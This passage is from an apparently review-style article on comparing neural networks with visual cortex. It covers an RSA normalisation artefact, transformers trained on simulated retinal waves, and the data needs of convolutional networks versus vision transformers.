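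The shared profile in the recordings favoured the untrained network because that network's responses had a similar structure. Its average response differs from filter to filter, and the April analysis did not subtract these averages. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the amplitude formula had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the untrained network's distances and 0.21 with the trained network's. The two networks were about equally good at predicting which images drive V1 strongly (0.189 and 0.187). The untrained network scored higher because its distances, like V1's, contained little besides amplitude. When Leutenegger statistically removed the amplitude from both the networks' and V1's distances, the untrained network's lead of 0.116 became a deficit of 0.009. Standardising the network's units also removed nearly all of the lead.

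### A fitted readout and a baseline without a network

The November paper also uses a ridge readout, the usual penalised linear fit, to compare the networks. The readout includes a separate constant for each voxel, so an average profile cannot affect its score. Leutenegger fixed the plan for this analysis before running it. The readout received the first layer's maps, averaged within each cell of a coarse grid, and its score is the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses in reliable V1 voxels. The table gives results for a 4×4 grid.

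| Input to the readout | THINGS | Natural Scenes Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and local contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Network trained by backpropagation | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 0.043 | 0.342 |

The trained network beat the untrained one in all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, at every grid size. In THINGS, it was ahead for all five random starting points. Its lead grew with finer grids, which keep more of the image's layout.

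The best predictor in the table is the average brightness and local contrast in each of the 16 cells, which comes to 32 numbers per image, compared with 512 for each network. It beat every version of the small network at every grid size in both datasets. Adding a network's responses to it did not improve the predictions in THINGS, but that result is hard to interpret because a single penalty covered both sets of inputs, and a version with separate penalties failed Leutenegger's check on the method.

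In an object-selective area further along the visual pathway, the brightness-and-contrast baseline did worse than both networks. In V1, the single brightness number from August reached 104% of the noise ceiling in THINGS but only 7% in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Brightness and contrast together, with a little information about position, are a strong competitor to the networks in V1 in both datasets.

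Leutenegger recommends normalising each voxel within its session, or over the images under comparison, and reporting whether the ranking of the models changes with this choice or with the centring of the network's units. Researchers should also repeat a ranking on a second dataset, report noise ceilings, test a simple baseline such as brightness and contrast, and avoid showing several people the images in the same order. Those who use an untrained network should explain how they set its batch normalisation. The recommendations allow a study to keep the average profile, as long as it shows how this affects the ranking. The profile carries information that standard RSA discards, and some researchers have proposed including it deliberately.

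### Limits, and the results that this case affects

All four papers are by one author, and most of the evidence concerns the first layer of one small network trained on 8,000 tiny images. Under RSA, both versions of that network reached only 10% to 15% of the noise ceiling in the Natural Scenes Dataset, so both are poor models of V1. The trained version consistently did better, but this does not show that training on objects produces a good model.

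Leutenegger wrote down 88 predictions before running the analyses that tested them, and 24 failed. In one failure that bears directly on the mechanism, the untrained network matched the amplitude of V1 better than the trained one in five of eight people, but Leutenegger had predicted at least six. Leutenegger later proposed that amplitude simply dominates the untrained network's distances, and made new predictions that succeeded. Leutenegger chose the thresholds and wrote the later predictions knowing the earlier results, so most of the successes are weaker evidence than confirmation by another group would be.

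The explanation is also incomplete for THINGS. A shared profile cannot affect Euclidean distance, but the untrained network still led by 0.023 on that measure in THINGS, though not in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The paper does not explain this.

This case undermines claims that untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 when the evidence is RSA with correlation distance and the average profile may still be in the data. Storrs and colleagues likewise found that one of their V1 comparisons reversed with the normalisation. Truzzi and Cusack also used RSA when they found random weights ahead of trained ones, but in IT, and Leutenegger did not reanalyse their data. In object-selective areas, leaving the profile in had a much smaller effect in the Natural Scenes Dataset, giving the untrained network a lead of 0.007, and the trained network stayed ahead in THINGS. The same artefact is therefore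 a possible but not obvious explanation of Truzzi and Cusack's result.

The normalisation of voxels cannot change results that involve no comparison with fMRI patterns. These include the preference of random filters for gratings, the restoration of pictures by a network fitted to one image, and the counts of face and number units. The advantage of convolution over attention that Kazemian and colleagues found also stands, because they fitted readouts, which absorb the average profile. The brightness-and-contrast baseline is a greater challenge to their predictions of early visual cortex. Fitting that baseline to the same recordings would show how much of the prediction requires a network.

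## Transformers trained on simulated retinal waves

Leutenegger found that training on photographs improved the match with V1 more for a vision transformer than for any of five convolutional networks, which suggests that a transformer gets more of its visual structure from data. Animals, however, have an organised visual system before they see anything. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (January 2026), Lalit Pandey, Justin Wood and Samantha Wood of Indiana University trained small transformers on simulated prenatal activity and report that the networks developed the organisation of a newborn visual system.

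Retinal waves are bursts of activity that start at random places in the retina and spread from cell to cell before the rods and cones mature. Markus Meister and colleagues first reported them in mammals in 1991. A wave reaches neighbouring cells at almost the same moment, so cells that fire together are probably close together. This timing could help the growing connections between eye and brain form an orderly map.

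Pandey and colleagues contrast two kinds of theory about how the visual system gets its layout. Instructional theories hold that genes specify it. Selectional theories hold that genes only build a flexible learner, which acquires the layout by adapting to its prenatal input. A transformer that developed the same layout from retinal waves would show that the layout can be learned this way.

### The evidence from newborn monkeys

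The comparison is based on three features of newborn visual systems: sensitivity to edges in early areas, sensitivity to shapes in later areas, and a retinotopic hierarchy in which receptive fields grow from one area to the next. The evidence is strongest for edge sensitivity, because physiologists have found orientation-selective cells in the V1 of young animals with little or no visual experience.

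The main source for the hierarchy is Arcaro and Livingstone's *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* (2017). They scanned two macaques aged 10 and 18 days. Pictures evoked almost no fMRI response at that age, so they recorded spontaneous activity in the dark and looked for regions whose activity fluctuated together. They took the borders of 16 visual areas from scans of the same monkeys at more than a year and a half old. In the newborns, each area's activity already correlated most strongly with that of the same area in the other hemisphere.

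Arcaro and Livingstone recovered the maps by dividing V1 into eight bands by distance from the centre of gaze and finding the band whose activity each voxel elsewhere followed most closely. The resulting positions differed by 2.2° on average from the maps measured later, within a region of 10°. Two positions drawn at random from that range would differ by 3.3° on average, so the newborn maps were real but coarse.

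They did not measure receptive fields in newborns. They assumed that receptive fields already grow along the hierarchy at birth because higher areas preferred coarser patterns in one monkey aged 110 days. They tested for a shape preference, for curved over straight patterns, in one monkey aged 186 days. The human evidence is also from older infants. Those with retinotopic maps in *Movies reveal the fine-grained organization of infant visual cortex* were between 4.8 and 23.1 months old. Edge sensitivity and coarse maps are therefore well supported as features of newborns, while the growth of receptive fields along the hierarchy and the shape preference are partly inferences.

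### The networks and their training

Pandey and colleagues built transformers in three sizes, with four, five or six layers and the same number of attention heads. The smallest has 23 million parameters and the largest 36.4 million. Each network divides a 64×64-pixel image into 64 patches of 8×8 pixels. The training frames came from a simulator by Keith Godfrey and Nicholas Swindale, with settings based on recordings from chicks. The largest training set had 160,000 frames. Three frames cover 300 milliseconds, so this is about four and a half hours of waves. The networks processed the set 100 times.

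The networks had no labels to learn from. The training objective moves the vectors of frames from the same 300-millisecond window closer together and pushes the vectors of other frames apart. Objectives of this kind usually have the form

loss(a) = −log( e^(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ e^(s(a, x)/τ) ),

where b is a frame from the same window as a, s is the similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other frames in the batch. The loss is small when a is much more similar to b than to the rest. Time supplies the only information about which frames belong together.

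### Three measurements and their results

To measure edge sensitivity, Pandey and colleagues used patterns of random black and white bars at ten angles from 0° to 90°. They averaged each layer's vectors over all patches, subtracted the mean over images and computed the similarity between every two images. They then correlated these similarities with a template in which similarity halves with every 10° of difference, from 0.5 at 10° to 0.002 at 90°. A high correlation means that the layer arranges the patterns by angle, but it does not identify any unit with a preferred orientation.

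The shape test used 16 objects, one for every combination of four shapes and four colours. Of the 120 pairs of objects, 24 share a shape and 24 share a colour, and the test compared the average similarity of the pairs in each group. A second set of 16 contained more realistic objects.

To measure receptive fields, they averaged the vectors of a central block of patches, such as 4 by 4, and computed how strongly each pixel of the image affected that average. A receptive field's size is the spatial variance of this gradient map. The variance would be about 170 square pixels if only the pixels of the central block mattered, all equally, and about 680 if every pixel of the image mattered equally.

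| Feature | Untrained | Trained on waves | Trained on scrambled waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines arranged by angle | In no layer | In early layers | In no layer |
| Objects grouped by | Colour | Shape, most clearly in later layers | No shape sensitivity |
| Growth of receptive fields with depth | Minimal | Clear | Minimal |

The results for untrained and trained networks held at all three network sizes, and the effects grew as the number of training frames rose from 10,000 to 160,000. Pandey and colleagues plot the scores as curves without tabulating them, so the size of the effects is hard to compare with other work.

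They take the scrambled condition as evidence that the smooth flow of time shapes the visual system. A simpler explanation is that scrambling left the networks with nothing to learn. If the shuffle paired each frame with a random partner and changed the partners after every pass, nothing in a frame could indicate its partner. In a batch of 128, a network that gave every frame the same vector would have a loss of log 127, or 4.84, and no network could reliably do better on new pairs. The control does show that the transformer's structure and the individual wave images are not enough without a learnable objective, but not that the objective has to involve time.

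This explanation assumes that frames moved between windows. According to the published description, the windows and the frames within them were shuffled, which could also mean each window kept its own three frames. In that case the pairs would have been the same as in normal training, and the complete failure to learn would be surprising.

### What averaging over patches removes

The untrained transformer's poor scores may be partly due to the measurement. A transformer first multiplies each patch by a matrix. Because this operation is linear, averaging the results over all patches gives the same answer as multiplying the average patch by the matrix, so light and dark bars in different patches can cancel. In a convolutional layer, the ReLU removes negative responses before the averaging.

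The invented example below applies the filter (1, −1) to three rows of pixels. The transformer's patch step applies it to separate pairs of pixels. The convolutional layer moves it one pixel at a time along each row, wrapping around at the end, and passes each response through a ReLU.

| Row of pixels | Average after the patch step | Average after convolution and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
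| 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The top two rows contain the same fine stripes, shifted by one pixel. The convolutional layer gives them the same value and the wider stripes a different one. The patch step puts the two fine patterns at opposite extremes, with the wide one between them. Similarly, in two dimensions, images of bars at the same angle but in different places can have unrelated averages, so the patch step appears not to arrange them by angle.

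The average patch keeps the picture's average colour, which would explain why untrained networks grouped objects by colour. The wave frames have no colour, so training on them did little to preserve colour distinctions. This may account for part of the shift from colour to shape.

The argument is exact only for the patch step, because the later blocks are nonlinear, but skip connections carry the patch step's output to every later layer. A test that did not average over patches, or that fitted a readout, would show whether the untrained networks lack information about orientation or whether averaging removes it.

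A more detailed test suggests that untrained transformers do have some orientation selectivity. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed transformers gratings at 36 angles, then squared and combined each unit's responses to four stripe positions so that light and dark would not cancel. They tracked a transformer with 632 million parameters as it trained on captioned photographs and compared it with the same network before training. Training increased the share of orientation-selective units in the early and middle layers but reduced it in the deep layers. Their criterion is lenient, because almost any response that changes gradually with angle will pass it.

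Mohan and colleagues also found that layers with low similarity scores can still contain information about angle. In all the trained models they tested, a linear readout explained more than 95% of the variance in angle, even in layers whose similarity scores had dropped. Edge sensitivity also peaked early and then faded in most transformers trained on photographs, so this pattern is not specific to retinal waves. The layer where it peaked depended strongly on the training objective. In a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, the similarity score kept rising up to the last layer.

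### The claim about convolutional networks

Pandey and colleagues chose transformers because they think convolutional networks cannot show how a visual system acquires its structure. They argue that local connections, pooling and a spatial hierarchy give even an untrained convolutional network oriented edge representations and a retinotopic hierarchy, though they do not claim that such a network is sensitive to shape.

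Receptive fields that grow with depth can be evidence of learning in a transformer, but not in a convolutional network of the usual design, where they grow with depth even before training.

The deep image prior is the wrong source for the claim about edges. Ulyanov and colleagues used their network to restore damaged pictures, to reconstruct photographs from the internal responses of a trained AlexNet, and to combine pictures taken with and without a flash. None of these experiments measures how a unit responds to lines at different angles. Saxe and colleagues' finding that pooled random filters respond most strongly to gratings would have been much better support, although it concerns single units in one layer and not the way a whole layer arranges images.

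Pandey and colleagues did not run their tests on a convolutional network, trained or untrained. The example with the filter (1, −1) suggests that an untrained one would arrange lines by angle better than an untrained transformer, since the ReLU comes before the averaging. How much better is unknown, so the paper contrasts the two architectures with test results only for the transformer.

### Constraints in the transformer

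The transformer also has spatial structure before training. Pandey and colleagues avoided convolutional layers when making the patches, but the patch step of any vision transformer is equivalent to a convolution, in this case with 8×8 filters.

Skip connections add a strong preference for local information. Each block adds the output of attention to the vector it received, so a patch's own content passes through unchanged. Before training, the attention weights are nearly equal, so each of the 64 patches contributes about 1/64 to the average. If the skip connection and the attention output counted equally, a patch's own content would have a weight of 1 + 1/64, which is 65 times the weight of any other patch.

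Huang, Kotar and colleagues (2024), in *Are ViTs as global as we think?*, confirmed this preference with the gradient method that Pandey's group later adopted. In both trained and untrained transformers, a patch's vector depended most strongly on the pixels in its own square. They also measured the attention output before the skip connection was added. In untrained networks, this output drew on the rest of the image almost uniformly. After training on photographs, it became much more local, and receptive fields grew with depth much as they do in convolutional networks. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports a similar difference in a trained transformer, where the central patch dominates after the skip connection but not in the attention output of later layers.

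Training therefore made attention in these networks more local, while causing the layer's overall output to draw on a wider area at greater depth. Pandey and colleagues measured only the overall output, and the growth they found probably reflects other patches gaining influence relative to the skip connection. Their calculation also subtracts the smallest gradient from each map, which removes part of any even background, so it may understate how much of the image an untrained network uses.

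An untrained transformer is already retinotopic in a basic sense, because each vector on the patch grid responds mainly to its own place in the image. The measurement relies on this by using the vectors at the centre of the grid. The untrained network lacks the increase in receptive field size. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) supports the view that training widens receptive fields. A large trained transformer had wider fields than a smaller trained one, but the two did not differ before training.

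### Convolutional networks trained on waves

If convolution already supplied all the visual structure that a network can learn from retinal waves, training a convolutional network on them would change little. Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues tested this with the 18-layer convolutional network ResNet-18 in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023). They used about 60,000 frames recorded from the retinas of young mice and about 237,000 simulated ones, with an objective that pulls together the representations of consecutive frames from the same wave. They then froze the network, fitted a linear readout on natural images and compared it with a readout fitted in the same way on a network with random weights.

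Training on waves helped most when the readout had to recognise ten pictures after they had moved by up to 16 pixels, and only slightly when it had to classify objects. Training can still improve the tolerance of shifts that convolutional networks are supposed to have built in, because strides and borders weaken it, as the experiments on one-pixel shifts showed.

Ligeralde and colleagues also tested the spatial and temporal structure of the waves separately. Shuffling the pixels within each frame but keeping the order of the frames still gave a moderate gain over random weights in the shifting task. Shuffling the order of the frames made the network worse than an untrained one. Real and simulated waves gave similar results. Adding the pixel-shuffled condition to the transformer experiment would test whether the shape of the waves matters for edge sensitivity.

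In *ReWaRD*, Cappell, Stoll and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 to classify still images of simulated waves by kind, using up to 4,096 kinds of wave and 2,000 images of each. The first-layer filters came to look like Gabor filters, which researchers often use to describe cells in V1. The training had no temporal objective, although the labels grouped frames from the same wave. The resemblance is weak evidence that waves are special, because convolutional designs learn oriented filters even from random noise, a 1986 finding by Ralph Linsker that Hadji and Wildes cite.

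Cappell and colleagues also compared their network with monkey recordings using Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. In each case below, they finished by training the network on the labelled photographs of CIFAR-100.

| Images used before CIFAR-100 | V1 score | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.389 | 60.3% |
| Retinal waves, 4,096 kinds | 0.444 | 72.3% |
| Computer-generated fractals | 0.506 | 71.2% |
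| ImageNet photographs | 0.458 | 79.5% |

Training first on waves improved both scores compared with starting from random weights, but fractals, which have no role in development, gave a better match with V1 and nearly the same accuracy. Before the CIFAR-100 stage, the fractal network's lead in matching V1 was larger, 0.572 to 0.434. When the final stage used ImageNet, the effect of waves on accuracy depended on the learning rate. Starting with waves raised accuracy from 68.2% to 71.0% at one rate and lowered it from 72.4% to 71.8% at a higher one. The comparison includes no untrained network, so it cannot show how much of the match with V1 comes from the architecture alone.

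### Innate and learned structure

Pandey and colleagues conclude that, if adapting to prenatal input is enough to reproduce the organisation of newborn visual systems, genes need not have a central role in guiding it. The experiment supports a limited version of this premise, since a network without built-in growth of receptive fields can acquire it from a few hours of simulated waves, along with some sensitivity to angle and shape. This weakens the argument that such structure must be innate because it is present at birth.

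An experiment on transformers cannot show whether animals acquire this structure in the same way. Jianhua Cang and colleagues concluded in 2005 that precise maps in the visual cortex of mice require patterned activity in the retina, so waves do matter to real brains. Arcaro and Livingstone attribute the early maps to both molecular cues and activity, which is compatible with that conclusion, since molecules could lay out a rough map that waves then refine.

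The simulation also contains innate structure. Godfrey and Swindale's model places cells on a regular grid and connects each one to its neighbours, so waves move smoothly. The transformer thus learns that nearby patches belong together from data whose source has local connections. An animal's genes help to build the corresponding retinal circuit, so they could shape the visual system indirectly, through the activity from which it learns.

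The experiment compared waves only with scrambled waves, so the effect may not depend on anything particular to the retina. Training the same transformer on other smooth movies, such as drifting blobs, would test this. Fractals worked well in the convolutional networks, which suggests that a good match with V1 does not require retinal waves.

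## Convolutional networks and transformers trained on growing numbers of images

The transformers trained on simulated retinal waves had to learn spatial structure that a standard convolutional network has before training. Many researchers infer that transformers need far more images than convolutional networks do. The idea goes back to the 2020 paper that introduced the vision transformer, in which Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the same designs on three photograph collections, the largest more than 200 times the size of the smallest.

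### The comparison of 2020

ImageNet has 1.3 million images, ImageNet-21k has 14 million, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection, has 303 million. Each network first learned to classify the images in one collection (pre-training) and then trained further on ImageNet (fine-tuning), so the final score was always its accuracy on new ImageNet photographs. The convolutional networks were mainly ResNets that Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues had trained on the same three collections for *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019). The largest has 152 layers, each four times the usual width, and 928 million parameters, compared with 86 million for ViT-B/16 and 307 million for ViT-L/16.

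| Pre-training images | ResNet-152, four times wider | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 81.30% | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| 14 million | 85.39% | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| 303 million | 87.54% | 84.15% | 87.12% |

With 1.3 million images, the ResNet was 3.4 points ahead of the better transformer, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, a sign of overfitting. With 303 million, the larger transformer nearly caught up with the ResNet. The table slightly favours the ResNet, which received images 480 pixels wide at the end of training, while the transformers received 384. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 512 pixels and averaged the weights over training steps, ViT-L/16 reached 87.76%, after about a fifteenth of the ResNet's pre-training time on the same kind of chip. The larger ViT-H/14 reached 88.55%.

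Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained smaller networks on random subsets of JFT-300M, with the same settings at every size. ViT-B/32, which uses 32×32 patches and runs slightly faster than ResNet-50, did much worse than ResNet-50 with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

### Why locality helps most when images are few

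An invented regression problem shows the trade-off. Suppose a value depends mostly on the 9 patches nearest to it, slightly on the other 187 patches in a 14 by 14 grid, and partly on noise. A local model fits 9 weights and a global model fits 196. If the inputs are independent and Gaussian, the noise has a variance of 1 and the distant patches contribute a variance of 0.05, the expected squared errors after n examples, beyond the unavoidable noise, are

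0.05 + 1.05 · 9 / (n − 10) for the local model, and 196 / (n − 197) for the global one.

| Examples | Local model | Global model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.083 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.002 |

The local model can never do better than 0.05, because it ignores the distant patches. The global model has no such limit, but it has to estimate 187 extra weights that are close to zero, and each estimate adds some noise. The two models perform equally well at about 4,000 examples. Real networks are far more complicated, but the same reasoning applies. A nearly correct constraint reduces the number of examples a model needs, and its small inaccuracy matters only when there are many examples.

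If this explains the 2020 results, a transformer should learn to use local information when it has enough images. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, by Maithra Raghu and colleagues, provides some evidence that it does. Transformers pre-trained on JFT-300M had both local and global attention heads in their lowest layers, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found. When ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 were trained only on ImageNet, their lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and their accuracy was much lower. This does not prove that the lack of local attention lowered the accuracy, because both may have had another cause, such as overfitting.

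### What differs inside the trained networks

Raghu and colleagues compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of images, each layer gives a table K of the similarities between every two images. CKA subtracts averages from the tables of two layers, K and L, and computes

CKA = Σ K′L′ / √( Σ K′² · Σ L′² ),

where K′ and L′ are the centred tables and the sums run over all their entries. The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Like RSA, this compares layers of different sizes without a fitted readout.

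In ResNets, the lower and higher layers formed distinct stages with little similarity. Transformers were much more uniform, and even their lowest and highest layers resembled each other. The lower half of the ResNet, about 60 layers, corresponded to roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's layers. The transformer therefore needed fewer layers to reach similar representations, probably because it can combine distant patches at once. Raghu and colleagues also compared attention heads from a transformer's first block with the lower ResNet layers. The most local heads were the most similar to those layers, and the similarity fell steadily for heads that attended further away.

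Skip connections account for much of the uniformity. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without them in one middle block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4%.

Transformers and ResNets also differ in how much location information they keep, because they produce their answers differently. In the last layer of a transformer, the vector for each patch still resembled that patch of the image, whereas the ResNet's vectors had largely lost their location. ResNets average over all positions before classifying, while the transformer reads its answer from the class token. A transformer trained with averaging also lost much of its location information, so attention alone does not preserve it.

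Training on 3% of JFT-300M, about 9 million images, produced lower layers very similar to those from training on the full collection. The higher layers needed much more data, especially in the larger model.

### The same transformer with a better training recipe

The first major qualification came within months, when Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the ViT-B/16 architecture on ImageNet alone in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. Their model, DeiT-B, reached 83.1% accuracy at 384 pixels, compared with 77.9% for the original ViT-B/16 trained on the same images. Since the architecture was also the same, the 5.2-point gain came from the training recipe.

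The recipe relied on augmentation, which alters the training images. RandAugment applies random distortions, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Repeated augmentation puts several altered copies of the same image in a batch. Touvron and colleagues removed or changed one part of the recipe at a time and measured accuracy at 224 pixels.

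| Change to the recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| No RandAugment | 79.6% |
| No repeated augmentation | 76.5% |
| No Mixup or CutMix | 75.8% |
| Plain SGD as the optimiser instead of AdamW | 74.5% |

Dropping either of two other regularisation methods made training fail, with accuracy around 4%, though Touvron and colleagues note that the remaining settings may no longer have been suitable. Because results can depend this much on training settings, it is risky to attribute a low score to the architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues deliberately left out extra regularisation in their subset experiment to measure the models' intrinsic properties, and this probably hurt the transformers more than the convolutional networks.

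Augmentation also supplies a prior through the data. Keeping the label "cat" on a cropped or distorted photograph of a cat adds knowledge about images that the 1.3 million photographs do not contain. DeiT therefore shows that a transformer can be trained well without hundreds of millions of photographs, but only with the help of that knowledge.

The fairest comparison in the study is between DeiT-B and RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network with 84 million parameters that Touvron and colleagues trained on the same images with the same augmentation. RegNetY-16GF reached 82.9% accuracy at 224 pixels, 1.1 points more than DeiT-B. When trained only on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it scored 98.0% and DeiT-B 97.5%. Touvron and colleagues enlarged those images to 224 pixels and trained for up to 7,200 passes, so a transformer can learn from a small collection if the training is long enough.

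### Learning from a convolutional teacher

Touvron and colleagues raised the transformer's accuracy further with distillation, in which a student network learns from a trained teacher's answers as well as the true labels. Their version uses the loss

½ · CE(student, true label) + ½ · CE(student, teacher's top label),

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the target label a low probability. They also added a distillation token, which works like the class token but learns to reproduce the teacher's label.

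The kind of teacher mattered more than its accuracy. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a small convolutional teacher with 80.0% produced one with 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues think the student inherits some of the convolutional inductive bias through the labels. Consistent with this, the distilled transformer disagreed with its convolutional teacher on 10.2% of test images, compared with 13.3% for DeiT-B without distillation. But any student trained on a teacher's labels should agree with it more. A teacher with a different architecture also makes different mistakes from the student, which could make its labels more informative whatever its bias. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to settle formally whether the student inherits the bias.

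With a longer training schedule and 384-pixel images, the distilled transformer reached 85.2%, about one percentage point higher than the 84.15% that ViT-B/16 reached after pre-training on 303 million images.

### A convolutional network with the transformer's recipe

The recipe also improves convolutional networks. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) applied the new training methods to ResNet-50, then changed its design step by step to resemble a Swin transformer, which restricts attention to small windows. The resulting family of networks, ConvNeXt, does not use attention.

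| Step | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
| New recipe, 300 passes instead of 90 | 78.8% |
| Different division of layers among the stages | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into 4×4 patches | 79.5% |
| Separate spatial filter for each map, more maps | 80.5% |
| Wider middle layer in each block, 7×7 filters | 80.6% |
| Fewer nonlinear functions | 81.3% |
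| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% |

The recipe added 2.7 points, and the design changes in the table added 2.6. Together they brought the network to 81.4%, slightly ahead of Swin-T, a transformer that needs about the same amount of computation. Further small changes, larger versions and pre-training on more images raised the family's best accuracy to 87.8%.

The comparison also shows that the labels "convolutional network" and "transformer" can mislead. Swin had borrowed locality and a hierarchy of stages from convolutional networks, and ConvNeXt borrowed patches, wide filters and the sparing use of nonlinearities from transformers. Liu and colleagues note that Swin and ConvNeXt have similar inductive biases, so a performance gap between them is weak evidence about the value of locality.

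### Equal computing budgets

Networks can also differ in accuracy because their training used different amounts of computation. To test for this, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained many networks on JFT-300M, where data were plentiful, and counted the arithmetic operations. Transformers needed two to four times less computation than ResNets to reach the same average accuracy. ViT-B/32 reached 80.73% with 55 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations), and ResNet-50 reached 77.54% with 50.

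"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also reports results for hybrids, in which a ResNet processes the image before a transformer. The smallest hybrid reached 84.90% accuracy with 106 exaFLOPs of training compute, more than ViT-B/16 achieved with 224. At about 1,600 exaFLOPs, a hybrid and a pure transformer both scored 87.12%. Early convolution therefore helped small models even when trained on 303 million images, but the benefit disappeared as the models grew.

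The ResNets in these tests followed a design from 2016. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pre-trained NFNets, a newer convolutional family, on JFT-4B, a collection of about 4 billion images. They compared their results with published scores for transformers pre-trained on the similar JFT-3B, and estimated how long each model would take to pre-train on Google's TPU-v4 chips.

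| Network | Pre-training, in TPU-v4 core hours | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With more augmentation during fine-tuning, the NFNet reached 90.4%. Smith and colleagues see no strong evidence that pre-trained transformers beat pre-trained convolutional networks in a fair comparison. But they had tuned the NFNets for TPU-v4 chips, and these networks run less well on other hardware. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports a slightly higher 90.88% for a hybrid network that combines convolution with attention, also pre-trained on JFT-3B.

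These comparisons make it possible to separate the effects of architecture from those of the training recipe and computing budget. A positive gap in the table below means the convolutional network was more accurate.

| Networks and training images | Matched | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Images | +3.4 |
| RegNetY-16GF and DeiT-B, ImageNet | Images, augmentation, parameters | +1.1 |
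| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, JFT-300M | Images, computation | −3.2 |
| NFNet-F7+ and SoViT-400m/14, JFT-4B and JFT-3B | Computation, roughly the images | 0.0 |

The gap in the second row is the best estimate of what convolution adds with about a million images, although it comes from only one pair of networks. It is about a third of the gap in the first row, so the training recipe and the much larger ResNet probably explain most of the 2020 difference on ImageNet. The third and fourth rows both compare networks matched for computation, but their results disagree because the convolutional designs differ. An improvement within one family can be larger than the difference between the families.

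Which of two networks ranks higher can also depend on whether researchers match them on classification speed or training time. At 224 pixels, RegNetY-16GF classified 335 images per second and DeiT-B 292, but RegNetY-16GF took 20% longer to train.

### The two families in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent vision models are transformers, but convolutional networks remain in use. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a transformer with 7 billion parameters. This transformer is a version of the model that Raugel and colleagues compared with the brain. With a linear readout, it averaged 93.0% on 12 small classification datasets, including 99.6% on CIFAR-10.

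The large model was trained on 1.7 billion images from public Instagram posts, and its developers then distilled it into smaller transformers and convolutional networks. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test of vision models on ultrasound images, includes four of these smaller models, two transformers with 86 and 307 million parameters and two ConvNeXts with 89 and 198 million. Their teacher was a transformer, whereas in 2020 Touvron's group had used a convolutional teacher to improve a transformer. The smaller models' scores therefore measure how well each design learns from a transformer, and are weak evidence about which design learns better from photographs alone.

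The readout also affects the scores. The developers released an ImageNet classifier only for the 7-billion-parameter model and reported the smaller transformers' accuracy only on a corrected set of labels. *CanViT* (2026) describes new linear readouts for five of these transformers, all of which matched or exceeded the best published scores on the corrected labels. The frozen networks were unchanged, so any gain came from the new readouts and the 512-pixel images used with them.

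Researchers still disagree about which architecture works better on small datasets. *X-Distill* (2026) credits convolutional networks with a "crucial edge in low-data regimes", which keeps them popular in medical diagnosis and factory inspection. *IBiT* (2025) takes the same view and modifies attention with learned masks that approximate convolution, so that a transformer can learn from smaller datasets without a teacher model. But in *SpiderNets* (2025), which predicts how much fear pictures of spiders cause, medium-sized pre-trained transformers offered the best balance of accuracy and efficiency with a few hundred labelled images, though ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, remained competitive.

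Much of this disagreement disappears if one counts all the images a network has learned from. A transformer pre-trained on millions of photographs may need only a few hundred labelled ones for a new task. Built-in locality should help most when no suitable pre-trained network exists.

### Newborn chicks and transformers

The amount of data a model needs can also be compared with what an animal needs. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave transformers about the same visual experience as newborn chicks. The same group later ran the experiment with retinal waves.

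The chick data came from an earlier study by Justin Wood. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in chambers where the only object was a virtual one rotating through 60° on a screen. In the second week, screens showed this object from the familiar view or one of 11 new ones, next to an unfamiliar object. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time with the object it knew. The chicks succeeded from all 12 views.

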